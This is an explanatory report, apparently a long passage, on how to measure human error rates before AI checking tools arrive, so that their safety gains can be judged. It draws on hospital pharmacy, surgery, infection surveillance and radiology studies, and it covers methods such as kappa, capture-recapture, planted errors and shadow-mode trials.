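# Measuring human error before AI oversight begins: baselines for judging safety gains

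## What is a pre-deployment baseline, and why is one needed?

A pre-deployment baseline is a measurement, usually an error rate, of how well people perform a task before an organisation brings in an AI system to check the work or take over part of the checking. The organisation needs a baseline to judge whether the system has improved safety. For example, a hospital can't show that new software made its pharmacy safer unless someone has measured how safe the pharmacy was without it.

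Baselines have become a practical concern because AI already does some safety work. Hospitals use it to detect injuries from treatment and to predict medication errors, according to a July 2026 commentary from the US National Academy of Medicine, which adds that the overall rate of patient harm has been hard to change. There is less evidence about the effects of such systems than about their accuracy. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a review of models that warn of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), covered 11 studies, only three of which tracked what happened to care and patients once the alerts were in use. *AI Monitoring*, from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, urges health systems to ask whether readmissions or deaths fell after a tool was introduced, but it does not mention measuring either one beforehand.

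### What AI oversight means

AI oversight here means using an AI system to check or monitor work that people previously checked alone, or to hold that work back until it passes. The work may come from people or from another AI.

Prescription review is the plainest case of AI oversight. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, tested a language model that flags doubtful prescriptions from a Chinese teaching hospital. A pharmacist then accepts or dismisses each flag. Software can also monitor patients on hospital wards. *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, a trial protocol, describes a model that predicts deterioration from patterns in nurses' record-keeping, treating these as a sign that nurses are watching a patient more closely. One model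 can also review another. Claude Code, a programming assistant from the AI company Anthropic, used to rely on its user to approve risky commands. Under the change announced in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a second model "reviews actions instead of you", according to Anthropic's documentation.

In this report, "oversight" means AI checking human work, though most writing on AI uses the word for people supervising the machine. The EU's AI Act, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Both kinds of oversight can happen at once, as when an AI checks prescriptions and the pharmacist supervises the AI by dismissing a bad flag.

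### Errors, near misses and harm

*Adverse Events, Near Misses, and Errors* (2019), from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's patient-safety site PSNet, defines an error as doing the wrong thing or failing to do the right one, with a bad outcome or a serious chance of one. Harm is the injury itself, and either can occur without the other. In one of PSNet's cases, a patient had a stroke during an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries. This was harm without error, because the doctors had good reason to order the procedure and carried it out properly.

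A near miss is an error that a person or system catches before it reaches or harms anyone. For example, a nurse brings pills to the wrong man in a shared room and he notices that they are not his, or a laboratory finds a mislabelled specimen in time. PSNet also counts errors that did no harm only through luck. Here the term covers only errors that were caught, because the purpose of AI oversight is to catch errors. If a patient swallows a wrong pill without ill effect, that is a harmless error but not a near miss. Under this definition, a good new checker can increase the number of recorded near misses, since every error it stops becomes one.

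A count of any of these means little without a denominator, the number of opportunities for the event to happen. The error rate is errors divided by opportunities to make one, such as orders filled or patients seen. IHI's *Patient Safety Definitions* calculates its rate of serious safety events by dividing them by the number of days patients spent in hospital. *Construction and refined management of a pre-prescription review system* (Gui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a machine-learning system that screens prescriptions at a hospital in Chongqing, China, where outpatient alerts rose from 115,452 in 2021 to 196,179 in 2024. The paper does not give yearly prescription totals beside the alerts, so a reader cannot tell whether doctors prescribed worse or the hospital issued more prescriptions. Pharmacists were also revising the system's rules throughout, which may also have affected the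 count.

The choice of denominator also matters. In the study by Liu and colleagues, senior pharmacists had judged 62 of 213 prescriptions inappropriate, and junior pharmacists working without the AI missed 28 of the 62. The missed errors were 13% of all prescriptions reviewed and 45% of the inappropriate ones. The catch rate, the share of real errors that a check finds, was therefore 55%.

A hypothetical hospital pharmacy fills 40,000 orders a month. Staff check the orders, and auditors then re-examine 2,000 of them. The auditors find an error that staff missed in 40 of those orders, or 2.0%. If the audited orders are typical, about 800 orders a month carry such an error. The 2.0% excludes near misses, which are errors that staff caught. If volume drops to 30,000 orders in a quiet month, the number of faulty orders drops to about 600, even though staff are no more accurate. The error rate,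 which is the pharmacy's baseline, is still 2.0%.

### The counterfactual

The safety gain from an AI is the difference between the error rate with it and the rate the same place would have had over the same months without it. The rate without the AI is a counterfactual, which the World Bank's *Research design for impact evaluation* describes as a statistical account of "what would have happened to specific individuals in an alternative scenario". Nobody can observe it, since a pharmacy that has the AI in March has no March error rate without it. A pre-deployment baseline is evidence about that rate, and the quality of the evidence depends on what else changed after the baseline was measured.

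A little algebra shows where things go wrong. Let B be the baseline rate, A the rate after the AI arrives, and C the rate that the audit would have found in that later period without the AI. A simple before-and-after comparison gives B − A, but the true gain is C − A, and

B − A = (C − A) + (B − C).

The comparison is right only when B equals C. Suppose the invented pharmacy's error rate falls from 2.0% (B) to 1.5% after it installs an AI checker. The apparent gain is 0.5 percentage points, or 200 orders a month. If the rate would have fallen to 1.7% (C) without the AI, the AI accounts for only 0.2 points, or 80 orders a month.

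The error term B − C can account for the entire apparent effect. *Health Care Hotspotting*, a randomised trial, tested a support programme for patients with very high use of health care. A comparison of the six months before and after enrolment suggested that the programme had cut admissions by 38 percentage points. But admissions fell by a similar amount among patients randomly assigned to go without it. On the trial's main measure, readmission within 180 days, the rates were 62.3% with the programme and 61.7% without. The uncertainty around the adjusted difference ranged from about 6 points in the programme's favour to almost 8 against, so a modest benefit remains possible, but one anywhere near 38 points does not.

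B − C also includes the effects of other projects that start at the same time. In *Digital health tools and point solutions*, a review of pitfalls in vendors' claims, Langer, Shaw and Glover (2026) give the example of a digital tool for stomach and bowel conditions. Its vendor points to lower costs, but the insurer has meanwhile begun moving procedures from hospitals to cheaper surgical centres.

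### Five ways a before-and-after comparison misleads

The error rate may already have been falling before the AI was introduced. Chen, Hemming and colleagues (2015), in *Secular trends and evaluation of complex interventions*, call this a rising tide. One of their examples is the second phase of the Safer Patients Initiative, a hospital safety programme. Nurses' monitoring of patients and the use of hand-washing materials improved in the participating hospitals, but they improved just as much in the control hospitals. A pharmacy whose error rate was already falling would credit its AI with improvement that would have happened anyway.

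The measuring method may change, meaning the definition, source, reviewer or threshold used to count events. In *Are We Safer Today?*, Bates, Lee and Mossburg (2025) cite injuries from care in 3.7% of hospital admissions in an older study and 23.6% in a newer one, and warn against comparing them directly because the detection method had changed. In Chongqing, the measuring method changed along with the tool. Gui and colleagues reported that 92.53% of prescriptions were acceptable before and 99.94% after, but said the "before" data came from an older screening program.

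The mix of cases may change, making the work easier or harder even if skill stays the same. Marang-van de Mheen, Abel and Shojania (2018), in *Mortality alerts, actions taken and declining mortality*, point out that a hospital which recognises sepsis earlier will label more mild cases as sepsis, so the death rate among patients with that label falls even if treatment is no better. *Impact of a Hospital Information System-Integrated Automated Dispensing Cabinet on Medication Use* compared an emergency department in September and October 2019 with the same department in May and June 2020, after the pandemic had arrived, when its patients may have been rather different.

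Regression to the mean is the tendency of an unusually high or low measurement to be followed by one closer to the average. Any measured rate depends on both a long-run level and luck, and an organisation that acts when the rate is at its worst is probably reacting partly to bad luck. The next rate tends to be better whatever the organisation does.

This matters for AI because managers often buy a checking tool after a bad spell. The invented pharmacy averages 40 errors per 2,000 audited orders, but chance alone varies the monthly count, with a standard deviation of √(2,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 6.3. The count therefore falls between 28 and 52 in roughly nineteen months out of twenty. Suppose the managers see a month with 52 errors, a rate of 2.6%, and install an AI checker at once. Even if the AI does nothing, the expected count for the next month is 40, which would look like a drop of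 almost a quarter in the error rate. A longer baseline reduces this effect. Averaging the bad month with eleven months of 40 errors gives a baseline of 2.05%.

A fall in deaths at English hospitals may be a real case of regression to the mean. A national surveillance system alerts a hospital when its deaths in a diagnosis or procedure group run well above expectation. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* (Cecil, Bottle and colleagues, 2018) found that risk-adjusted mortality fell by 61% in the nine months after alerts sent between 2011 and 2013, with a 38% drop in the first month. Marang-van de Mheen and colleagues doubted that better care could explain this, though they conceded that they could not prove regression to the mean. They thought it implausible that so many hospitals would succeed so quickly, and they noted the lack of good evidence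 that the recommended package of early treatment saves lives in sepsis, the most common trigger. A comparison with hospitals that had equally bad figures but received no alert would have done much to settle whether the alerts reduced deaths.

In a study of community care teams by the Health Foundation, a British charity, doctors referred patients whose emergency admissions had jumped in the previous three months, and admissions dropped after referral. The charity's *Why before-and-after analyses can give misleading results* (2018) reports that admissions also dropped in a comparison group of matched patients who had the same jump but never saw the teams.

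People work differently when they know that someone is watching, which researchers call the observation effect or Hawthorne effect. *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations* (Rahe, Exner and Kruse, 2026) measured it in a German intensive care unit, where dispensers logged every use of hand sanitiser around the clock and a student openly observed ten morning sessions. With the student there, staff cleaned their hands on 70% of the occasions that called for it, and dispenser use fell back as soon as the sessions ended. From the dispenser counts, the paper estimates unobserved compliance at about 53%. That estimate is somewhat high, since the published counts of 3.9 uses per patient per hour with the observer and 2.6 without would imply something nearer 47%. *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance*, from an intensive care unit in São Paulo, reports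 a similar gap, with 64.7% compliance over 484 opportunities when observers were present and 40.3% over 26,421 when only sensors were monitoring.

This effect can bias an evaluation of AI in either direction. If auditors observe the pharmacists during the baseline and leave once the AI is running, the baseline error rate will be too low and the AI's gain will look too small. If staff know that managers are studying the rollout, they may take more care in the later period, and the evaluators will credit the AI with the improvement. That extra care protects patients while it lasts, but the German result suggests that it may stop when the observation does. An AI that logs everything might sustain it after the evaluation team leaves.

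One remedy is not to tell people what the evaluation measures. To find out how well people review Claude Code's commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not for what, and replaced one approval request per session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers caught it 143 times, or 13.6%. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests, so the baseline depends on when in a session it is measured. The testers also worked in a mock environment. Developers might look harder when their own files are at stake, so the true human rate could be higher than the one measured by Anthropic, which sells Claude Code.

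## How are human errors counted, and how much does the method change the rate?

An error enters an organisation's figures only if someone or something detects it, classes it as an error and records it, and every counting method misses some. Leaving false alarms aside, the recorded rate is the true error rate multiplied by the share of errors the method captures. It can therefore change because people make more or fewer errors, or because the method captures a different share of them. An AI checker will probably change that share, since it can log everything it flags. The best measurements of the share come from hospitals, where researchers have used two or more methods on the same patients or doses.

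### Voluntary incident reports

In a voluntary reporting system, staff fill in a form when they notice an error, and a safety team counts the forms. The method is cheap, and the reports can reveal weak points that nobody would otherwise see. It misses errors that nobody noticed, as well as those that staff noticed but didn't report because they had no time, were afraid or thought the error too minor.

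Incident reports capture very few medication errors. Westbrook, Li and colleagues, in *What are incident reports telling us?*, audited 3,291 patient records at two Sydney teaching hospitals and found 12,567 prescribing errors, of which staff had reported about 1.2 per thousand. Li, Badgery-Parker and colleagues, in *Paediatric medication incident reporting*, found that 36 of 11,302 prescribing errors at two Australian children's hospitals had a report. Of the 2,224 errors that could have been serious, staff had detected 580 and reported 25. Even if staff had reported every one they detected, the reports would have missed about three-quarters of the 2,224. Observers on the same project recorded 2,883 errors in giving medicines, 144 of which were associated with harm to a child, and none of these had a report.

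Report counts can also rank hospitals in the wrong order. In Sydney, the hospital with more incident reports had fewer errors at audit. Mulac and Granås (2022) reviewed 13 studies that compared methods directly, and note in *Detecting Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events* that a high reporting rate may reflect staff who take reporting seriously. Their review puts the share of incidents that reporting systems detect at 5–10%, and another review, *Trigger Tool–Based Automated Adverse Event Detection in Electronic Health Records*, puts it at 2–8%.

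Hospitals catch more injuries when they look for them and pool all their detection systems, but they still miss many. For *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, HHS OIG, the inspector general of the US health department, asked hospitals about injuries that its own investigation had already found among Medicare patients. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, 154 hospitals answered about 266 injuries. Their systems had not captured 49% of the injuries, and the inspectors could not tell whether they had captured another 16%. In 46% of the missing cases, staff had not regarded the event as harm, which reflects how they defined harm rather than dishonesty. In a 2012 report, HHS OIG had put the missing share at 86%. Capture has probably improved since then, but by an uncertain amount, because the later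 share would be 65% if all the unclear cases were also missing.

### Chart review and trigger tools

In a chart review, a trained reader goes through a patient's whole record looking for errors or injuries. This works well for prescribing errors, because the prescription is itself the evidence, but it misses errors that leave no trace, as when a nurse unknowingly gives the wrong tablet and records the right one. Records also omit anything patients never reported. In one of the 13 studies that Mulac and Granås reviewed, interviews with 988 discharged patients found 135 injuries from medicines, compared with 32 in their medical records. Chart review is also slow, taking 55 person-hours a week in another of the studies, compared with 11 for a computer search and five for voluntary reporting.

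A trigger tool shortens record review by having reviewers first search for signs that harm may have occurred, such as a very low blood sugar or a dose of naloxone, which reverses an opioid overdose. Typically a nurse screens the records and a doctor then decides whether an injury occurred. The Global Trigger Tool, a widely used version, allows about 20 minutes per record and tracks a rate over time using small random samples, such as ten records twice a month. An adapted version of this tool produced the higher of the two injury rates that Bates and colleagues warned against comparing.

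Trigger tools look for harm, so they miss most errors that caused none, including near misses. Their results also depend on how well the triggers suit the patients. In a study of 369 children, researchers combining several methods identified 33 harmful medication errors, and the standard trigger list detected none. When they added pain and nausea or vomiting to the list, it detected 19. False alarms are also common. On one surgical ward, triggers led reviewers to check the records of 61% of patients, and they found drug injuries in 3.4%.

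### Direct observation

An observer, usually a nurse or pharmacist, watches colleagues give medicines and compares each dose with the prescription. Observation finds the most errors of any method because it doesn't depend on written records or on staff reporting errors. *Beyond Human Error* (Yun and van Zundert, 2026) cites a review of intensive care in which observers found 0.95 medication errors per patient per day and voluntary reporting found as few as 0.02, a nearly fifty-fold difference.

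Observers tend to miss harm, which may appear hours after they have left. They are also expensive, so hospitals use them for short periods. Their presence changes behaviour too, as the hand-hygiene studies showed.

Even when observers watch doses being given, the error rate depends on what they count as an error. In Sydney, observers found at least one error in 27.4% of the doses they watched. *How to get over with medication errors underestimation?*, a study of three transplant wards, reported 98.8%. Part of the gap is a real difference in errors, since the second study covered intravenous medicines, which are harder to prepare and give. But studies also differ in whether they count poor sterile technique or a dose given at the wrong time as an error.

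### Automated surveillance

Automated surveillance applies rules, often the same triggers that human reviewers use, to every patient's electronic data. Staff may then check what the software flags. The software can run continuously at little extra cost, but it depends on what the hospital has coded. In one study of children's medication, software did not detect doses that nurses had failed to give, and only incident reports revealed them.

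*Clostridioides difficile surveillance* (Stanciu, Dolcé and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of counting hospital-acquired infections with *C. difficile*, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea, at 16 Quebec hospitals over nine years. Infection specialists, who judged each patient's symptoms and test results, counted 3,211 infections. Software that used only laboratory results and admission and discharge dates counted 4,708, or 47% more.

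A review of 49 of the extra cases found that some patients fell ill soon after admission but were tested a day late, so the software counted infections that had started outside the hospital. Others carried the bacterium without being ill from it. Both methods still showed the same downward trend, so a hospital that kept to either one would have seen that infections were falling.

### Several methods on the same work

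The table shows four of the comparisons that Mulac and Granås reviewed. A dash means that the researchers did not use the method or the review gives no count for it.

| Work examined | Events found in all | Staff reports | Record review | Triggers or software | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,556 doses in a study of 36 facilities | 457 errors | 1 | 17 | – | 300 |
| Nine wards over eight months | 617 drug injuries | 23 | 398 | 275 | – |
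| 369 children on four wards | 33 harmful errors | 5 | 27 | 0, then 19 with added triggers | 0 |
| 2,137 surgical admissions | 195 drug injuries | – | 96 | 102 | – |

Observation finds the most errors in giving medicines but the fewest harmful errors in the children's study, so no method can serve as the standard for all the others. The methods also find different events. In the surgical study, record review and software found nearly equal numbers of injuries, but only 3% of the injuries were found by both.

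An organisation also cannot use another's ratio between detection methods to adjust its own error counts, because the ratio varies by site. Another study in the review found that software detected 3.6 times as many drug injuries as voluntary reporting at a university hospital, and 12.3 times as many at a community hospital.

### How a change of method creates false losses and false gains

At Tsukazaki Hospital in Japan, Tabuchi, Ishitobi and colleagues evaluated an AI they had built for eye surgery (*Large-scale observational study of AI-based patient and surgical material verification system*, 2024). A nurse uses a tablet to photograph the patient's face, the eye prepared for surgery and the packaged lens, and the software checks that each is the right one. The team compared 18,767 operations from March 2019 to March 2021 with 18,762 from March 2022 to March 2024, excluding the development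 period in between.

Before the AI was introduced, staff reported near misses to their department head, and they reported nine (0.048% of operations). Afterwards the AI logged 30 (0.16%): 26 mistakes in preparing lenses and four surgical drapes placed for the wrong eye. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0007).

Better detection is a simpler explanation for these figures than staff becoming more than three times as likely to prepare the wrong lens or the wrong eye. The mistakes came before the AI's check, so the check itself did not cause them. The work barely changed, with lens implants making up 51.4% of operations in the first period and 51.8% in the second. In the first period, however, a mistake was recorded only if someone noticed and reported it, while in the second the software logged it. If staff made near misses at the later rate in both periods, they reported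 about 30% of them in the first. Staff may also have prepared lenses less carefully once they knew a machine would check. The hospital could have tested this by running the software in shadow mode during the first period.

Errors that reached a patient also rose, from one to five, though none did lasting harm. Tabuchi and colleagues attribute this mostly to better detection as well. That explanation is less convincing here, because in four of the five cases staff had not used the AI check, so its log can hardly have revealed the errors. In the fifth, the software flagged a misplaced drape, but the nurse tried eight times to alert the surgeon without success, and the patient received an anaesthetic injection in the wrong eye. With so few cases, the rise could be due to chance (p = 0.125). The AI had also not learned to recognise the lens models used in 7.3% of lens operations.

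The invented pharmacy shows how far a better log can distort the picture. About 800 errors a month get past its staff. Suppose staff later discover and report 5% of these, so that the incident system records 40. (The audit's 40 errors came from a sample of 2,000 orders, and the match is a coincidence.) The pharmacy then installs an AI, true errors fall to 600 a month, and the AI logs 80% of them, or 480. The record has risen twelvefold while the pharmacy has become safer:

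(600 / 800) × (80% / 5%) = 0.75 × 16 = 12.

The opposite mistake is harder to spot because it looks like success. Suppose that before the AI arrives, auditors read all 2,000 sampled orders and find 40 errors, a rate of 2.0%. Afterwards, to save time, they read only the sampled orders that the AI flags, which include 60% of the faulty ones. If staff are as accurate as before, the auditors will find 24 errors and report a rate of 1.2%, an apparent 40% reduction even though the number of errors has not changed.

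A real switch of method could have an effect of similar size. In Quebec, the software counted 7.24 infections per 10,000 patient-days and the specialists counted 4.94. A hospital group that moved from software to specialists would have recorded a 32% fall in its infection rate with no change in actual infections.

### Reviewer agreement and the errors nobody finds

Audits of the same type can still give different error counts if the reviewers disagree about which orders contain errors. Suppose two reviewers independently read the same 3,750 orders from the invented pharmacy. One flags 60 errors and the other 50, and 40 of these are the same. The reviewers agree on 3,720 orders, or 99.2%. Because errors are rare, this figure is a poor measure of how consistently they identify errors. Two people who flagged 60 and 50 orders at random would agree on about 97.1%, nearly all of them orders that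 neither had flagged.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. The two reviewers' kappa is (0.992 − 0.971) / (1 − 0.971), or about 0.72. If they had only 10 errors in common, they would still agree on 97.6% of orders, but kappa would drop to 0.17. For the Global Trigger Tool, *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool* cites a systematic review that found raw agreement of 83–94% and an average kappa of 0.65. When kappa is low, changing reviewers between the baseline and the follow-up can by itself change the measured rate.

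Kappa measures consistency, and two reviewers can agree perfectly while missing the same errors. Capture–recapture is a way to estimate how many errors both have missed. Ecologists use it to count animals by marking one catch, releasing it and seeing how many marked animals turn up in the next. Here the first reviewer's 60 errors are the marked animals. The second reviewer found 40 of them, or two-thirds. If she finds two-thirds of all errors, then her 50 are two-thirds of the total, which is

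60 × 50 / 40 = 75.

The two reviewers found 70 different errors between them, so the estimate implies five more that neither found. This puts the error rate at 75 in 3,750, or 2.0%, whereas each reviewer working alone would have reported 1.6% or 1.3%.

The calculation assumes that an error one reviewer misses is no harder for the other to find. This is often false because some errors are hard for everyone, and when both reviewers miss the same ones, the estimate is too low. If the orders contained another 25 errors that nobody could detect from the paperwork, the true total would be 100, but the formula would still give 75.

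The estimate can also be too high when two methods specialise in different events. In the nine-ward study, the three methods found 398, 275 and 23 injuries, a total of 696, of which only 617 were distinct. At most 79 injuries can therefore have appeared in both the record review and the software's results, so the formula gives a total of at least 398 × 275 / 79, or about 1,385. Some of the extra injuries may be real, but the overlap was probably small largely because the methods were good at finding different things. Disagreement about definitions also raises the estimate. The reviewers with only 10 errors in common would get an estimate of 300, mostly because they disagreed and not because errors were hidden.

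Capture–recapture therefore works best when both reviewers use the same definition and have already shown reasonable agreement. Tabuchi and colleagues suggest using it to correct for under-reporting before AI is introduced. An organisation can avoid the assumption about hidden errors by planting known errors in the work, because it then knows the total.

### When the definition stays the same and the count does not

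An English programme to reduce infections from central lines, the tubes that deliver drugs into large veins, gave every participating intensive care unit the same definitions. Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues (2012) studied how the units used them. They observed 17 units for about 855 hours and held 93 interviews there, plus 29 by telephone.

*What counts?* (Dixon-Woods, 2013) reports that hospital units did not count central line infections the same way. They used three different systems for collecting the data and two definitions of an infection. The stricter definition required two blood samples, one from the line and one from elsewhere in the body, that both grew the same organism. Many laboratories were not equipped for this, so most reported infections met the looser definition, which needed one sample and a doctor's judgement. Doctors also differed in how often they sent samples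 and how readily they suspected the line as the source. A unit that tested more would tend to find more infections, even if its care was just as good.

The denominators also varied. Some units excluded low-risk patients, such as those who had a line for a few hours after heart surgery, which makes a unit's rate look worse. Others excluded unusually complicated patients, which probably makes the rate look better.

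The researchers found little or no sign that hospitals were manipulating their figures to protect their reputations, and called the variation "largely artless rather than artful". An evaluator looking only for cheating would have missed it. A unit can change its rate in good faith by buying new testing equipment or hiring a doctor who tests more often. If it does so in the month an AI is introduced, the change will be attributed to the AI.

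These infections can be measured well. Bates and colleagues report that the US rate fell by more than 80%, and they list a reliable measure from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) among three factors behind the success. The English programme based its definitions on the CDC's, so a sound definition guarantees a consistent count only if people also test, judge and exclude patients in the same way.

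The threshold for calling something an error may matter even more. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) measured its effect directly for AI scribes, which draft a doctor's notes from a consultation. The study used AI models to search for errors in 565 notes that three commercial scribes had written from 142 consultations. The models found 13,678 possible errors, set aside the less important ones and passed 5,898 to a strict review panel, which confirmed 618. By this standard, 31.3% of notes contained at least one error.

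The researchers then had one model judge the 1,295 possible errors in 115 of the notes twice, with the same evidence but different instructions. The strict version told the model to reject a possible error if there was any defensible reason to do so. The lenient version told it to keep anything that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note went into the record. The model confirmed 9.3% of the possible errors under the strict instructions and 79.0% under the lenient ones, and the share of notes with at least one confirmed error rose from 28% to 97%.

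The error rate also depended on the reviewer. A model from a different developer, working under the strict instructions, flagged 54.8% of the notes, about twice as many. Across the whole set, the two models agreed on 86.2% of the possible errors, but their kappa was only 0.44.

Nobody knows which percentage is correct. Two clinicians who did not know the panel's verdicts reviewed samples of the possible errors. They judged 32 of the 33 confirmed errors to be genuine, but also all 13 of the rejected ones, which suggests that the strict count is too low. However, they accepted 45 of 46 items, so they may simply have been inclined to accept whatever they were shown. Clinicians' judgments are not a firm standard either. In a separate study that Fox and colleagues cite, ten clinicians judging possible errors in clinical notes reached an agreement score of just 0.24 on a scale similar to kappa.

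A change in the threshold for what counts as an error could easily be mistaken for an improvement. Fox and colleagues describe how a vendor's research team relabelled reasonable clinical inferences as acceptable, which cut the flagged rate on the same notes from 35.2% to 9.1%. A company that made this change between its baseline and its follow-up could report a 74% reduction in errors without any change in the notes.

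### One measuring method for both periods

The remedy is to use the same definition, source, reviewers and threshold in both periods. In the invented pharmacy, auditors would keep reading 2,000 randomly chosen orders a month after the AI arrives, whether or not the AI has flagged them, and apply the same written rules. The AI's log is useful for finding and fixing errors, but the pharmacy can't compare it with incident reports from the year before. Where possible, reviewers should not know which period an order comes from, because people who expect an AI to help may judge borderline cases more leniently once it is in use. Mixing older orders in with new ones would help to hide the dates, and re-scoring the older orders can also show whether the reviewers' standard has drifted.

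When the method has to change, for example because a hospital replaces its record system, the organisation should run the old and new methods side by side on the same work for long enough to learn how they relate. Stanciu and colleagues did this in Quebec and found that subtracting 1.46 from the software's infection rate and dividing the result by 1.12 gave a good estimate of the specialists' rate. This correction turns the software's overall rate of 7.24 into 5.16, close to the specialists' 4.94.

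The ratio between the two methods ranged from 0.74 to 2.92 across the 16 hospitals, so a correction factor based on the whole group could be badly wrong for any one of them. Each hospital would need to use both methods for a period before the AI starts to influence staff. The AI may prevent the errors that one method finds easily and leave those that the other finds. That would change the ratio, and a ratio measured afterward would no longer apply to the baseline.

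## How much does the human check catch, and what could an AI add?

The invented pharmacy's error rate of 2.0% depends on how many orders arrive with an error and how many of those errors staff catch. Suppose that 6.7% of orders arrive with one, which is 2,680 of the 40,000 a month, and that staff catch 70% of them. They miss the other 30%, or about 800 orders. If r is the incoming error rate and c is the catch rate, the error rate after checking is

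r × (1 − c) = 6.7% × 0.30 = 2.0%.

An incoming rate of 4% and a catch rate of 50% would produce the same result, and so would 10% and 80%.

An evaluator who knows only the final rate can therefore misjudge an AI. If better prescribing software cuts incoming errors to 5%, the rate after checking drops to 1.5% even if the AI catches nothing that staff would have missed. If incoming errors rise to 10% while the AI raises the share caught to 80%, the final rate stays at 2.0% and the AI appears to have had no effect.

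Audits of finished orders can't separate these effects because they count only the errors that got through. The pharmacy could add the errors that staff corrected only if staff logged every correction, which is unlikely given the incident-reporting studies. It can measure the catch rate more reliably by planting known errors or running the AI in shadow mode.

A baseline also needs the false-alarm rate, the share of sound orders that a check wrongly flags, because a checker who rejected every order would catch every error. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) tested language models for this problem by giving them pairs of clinical notes, one correct and one with an error substituted into it. A model passed only if it flagged the faulty note and cleared the other, which random guessing would achieve 25% of the time. The vast majority of the models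 scored below 25%, although their overall scores looked reasonable, because they tended to give both notes the same verdict.

### Planting known errors

Planting errors, as Anthropic did with its dangerous commands, lets researchers calculate the catch rate directly. Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025) tested pharmacists this way in *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*. Thirty US pharmacists compared photographs of filled bottles with reference pictures and accepted or rejected each one. They judged 100 bottles without help and 100 with AI advice, and 24 of each 100 contained the wrong medicine. Without help, they caught 81.2% of the wrong fills and rejected 5.4% of the correct ones.

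Even with a false-alarm rate of 5.4%, many flags can be mistaken if errors are rare. In the experiment, about 83% of the pharmacists' rejections would have been right. At the same false-alarm rate, staff at the invented pharmacy would wrongly stop about 2,000 of the 37,320 correct orders each month while catching 1,876 faulty ones, so more than half of their flags would be mistaken.

The catch rate probably depends on how common errors are. In an experiment reported in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Radiologists and airport screeners also miss more when targets are rare, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. Lester and colleagues put real dispensing errors at about 1.5% of prescriptions, so pharmacists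 at work may well catch less than the 81.2% measured when 24% of bottles were wrong.

Planting errors can also change the behaviour it is meant to measure. The study of probe trials examined whether planting extra targets makes people miss fewer real ones. A pharmacy that wants a baseline should therefore plant few errors. Adding 200 a month to 40,000 orders would raise the incoming error rate by only half a percentage point.

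Staff shouldn't know which orders are tests. Forensic laboratories have to give their analysts proficiency tests, and the analysts usually know when they are being tested. *Blind testing in firearms* warns that this may inflate accuracy through the observation effect. The Houston Forensic Science Center instead mixes test cases into its ordinary work. Its team first studied how each section received evidence, so that the test cases would look real (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019, *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*). A pharmacy copying this would also need someone to track every planted order and remove it before it reached a patient.

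Planted errors measure the catch rate only for the kinds of error planted, and obvious ones would make that rate look too high. Real past errors avoid this problem. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, collected 95,582 radiology reports from a hospital in Kunming, China, where junior doctors draft the reports and senior ones review them. Two senior radiologists re-read the reports and found that 4.6% still contained an error in the text, such as "left" for "right". That is an error rate after checking, like the pharmacy's 2.0%. Nobody counted the errors that the routine review had already fixed, so the review's catch rate is unknown.

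The team then gave 300 of the faulty reports to three radiologists and to Qwen3, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The radiologists found and correctly classified between 45% and 67% of the errors, and the model 96%. The radiologists probably noticed more, because errors they put in the wrong category counted as misses. Since every report contained an error, the test couldn't show how often they would have flagged a sound one. On the full collection, which included sound reports, the model found 99% of the faulty reports, and one in ten of its flags was wrong.

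### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the AI checks live orders while staff, who can't see its output, check the same orders as usual. A log records the AI's verdict on each order. Auditors who have seen neither verdict then decide whether the order was faulty. They have to examine it as it arrived, because staff will have corrected the errors they caught.

Some organisations already use shadow mode to test an AI safely. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an evaluation in England's National Health Service that hid the AI's output from radiologists and reviewed it afterwards. Researchers in Kenyan clinics ran an AI in the background for comparison, as a later section describes. Silent trials like these vary widely in practice, and *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a review that found no formal guidance on them.

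For a baseline, the main benefit is a pair of independent judgements on every case. Suppose the pharmacy samples 2,000 incoming orders, of which 134 are faulty, and the AI catches 80% of errors. The results might look like this:

| Faulty orders | AI catches | AI misses |
|---|---|---|
| Staff catch | 85 | 9 |
| Staff miss | 22 | 18 |

Staff caught 94 of the 134 errors, or 70%. The AI would have caught another 22, and both would have missed the remaining 18. Auditors who read only flagged orders would miss those 18, count only 116 errors, and put the catch rate at 81% for staff and 92% for the AI.

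The 22 errors pose an ethical problem because the software identified them and the hospital would have sent the orders out anyway. A separate pharmacist could review the AI's flags after staff sign off an order and before the medicine leaves, which would protect patients without influencing the human check.

Shadow mode can't show what staff will do when they see the AI's advice. *High Time for Pathology AI* points out that a silent deployment can measure accuracy on incoming cases but can't directly show whether workload or reporting time falls. The pharmacy can calculate how many errors both staff and the AI would miss if staff kept working exactly as before, then consider how much the AI's advice might change the way they work.

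### When both miss the same error

Let h be the share of errors that staff miss and a the share that the AI misses. If a flag from either one leads to a correction, an error escapes only when both miss it. The share that escapes is

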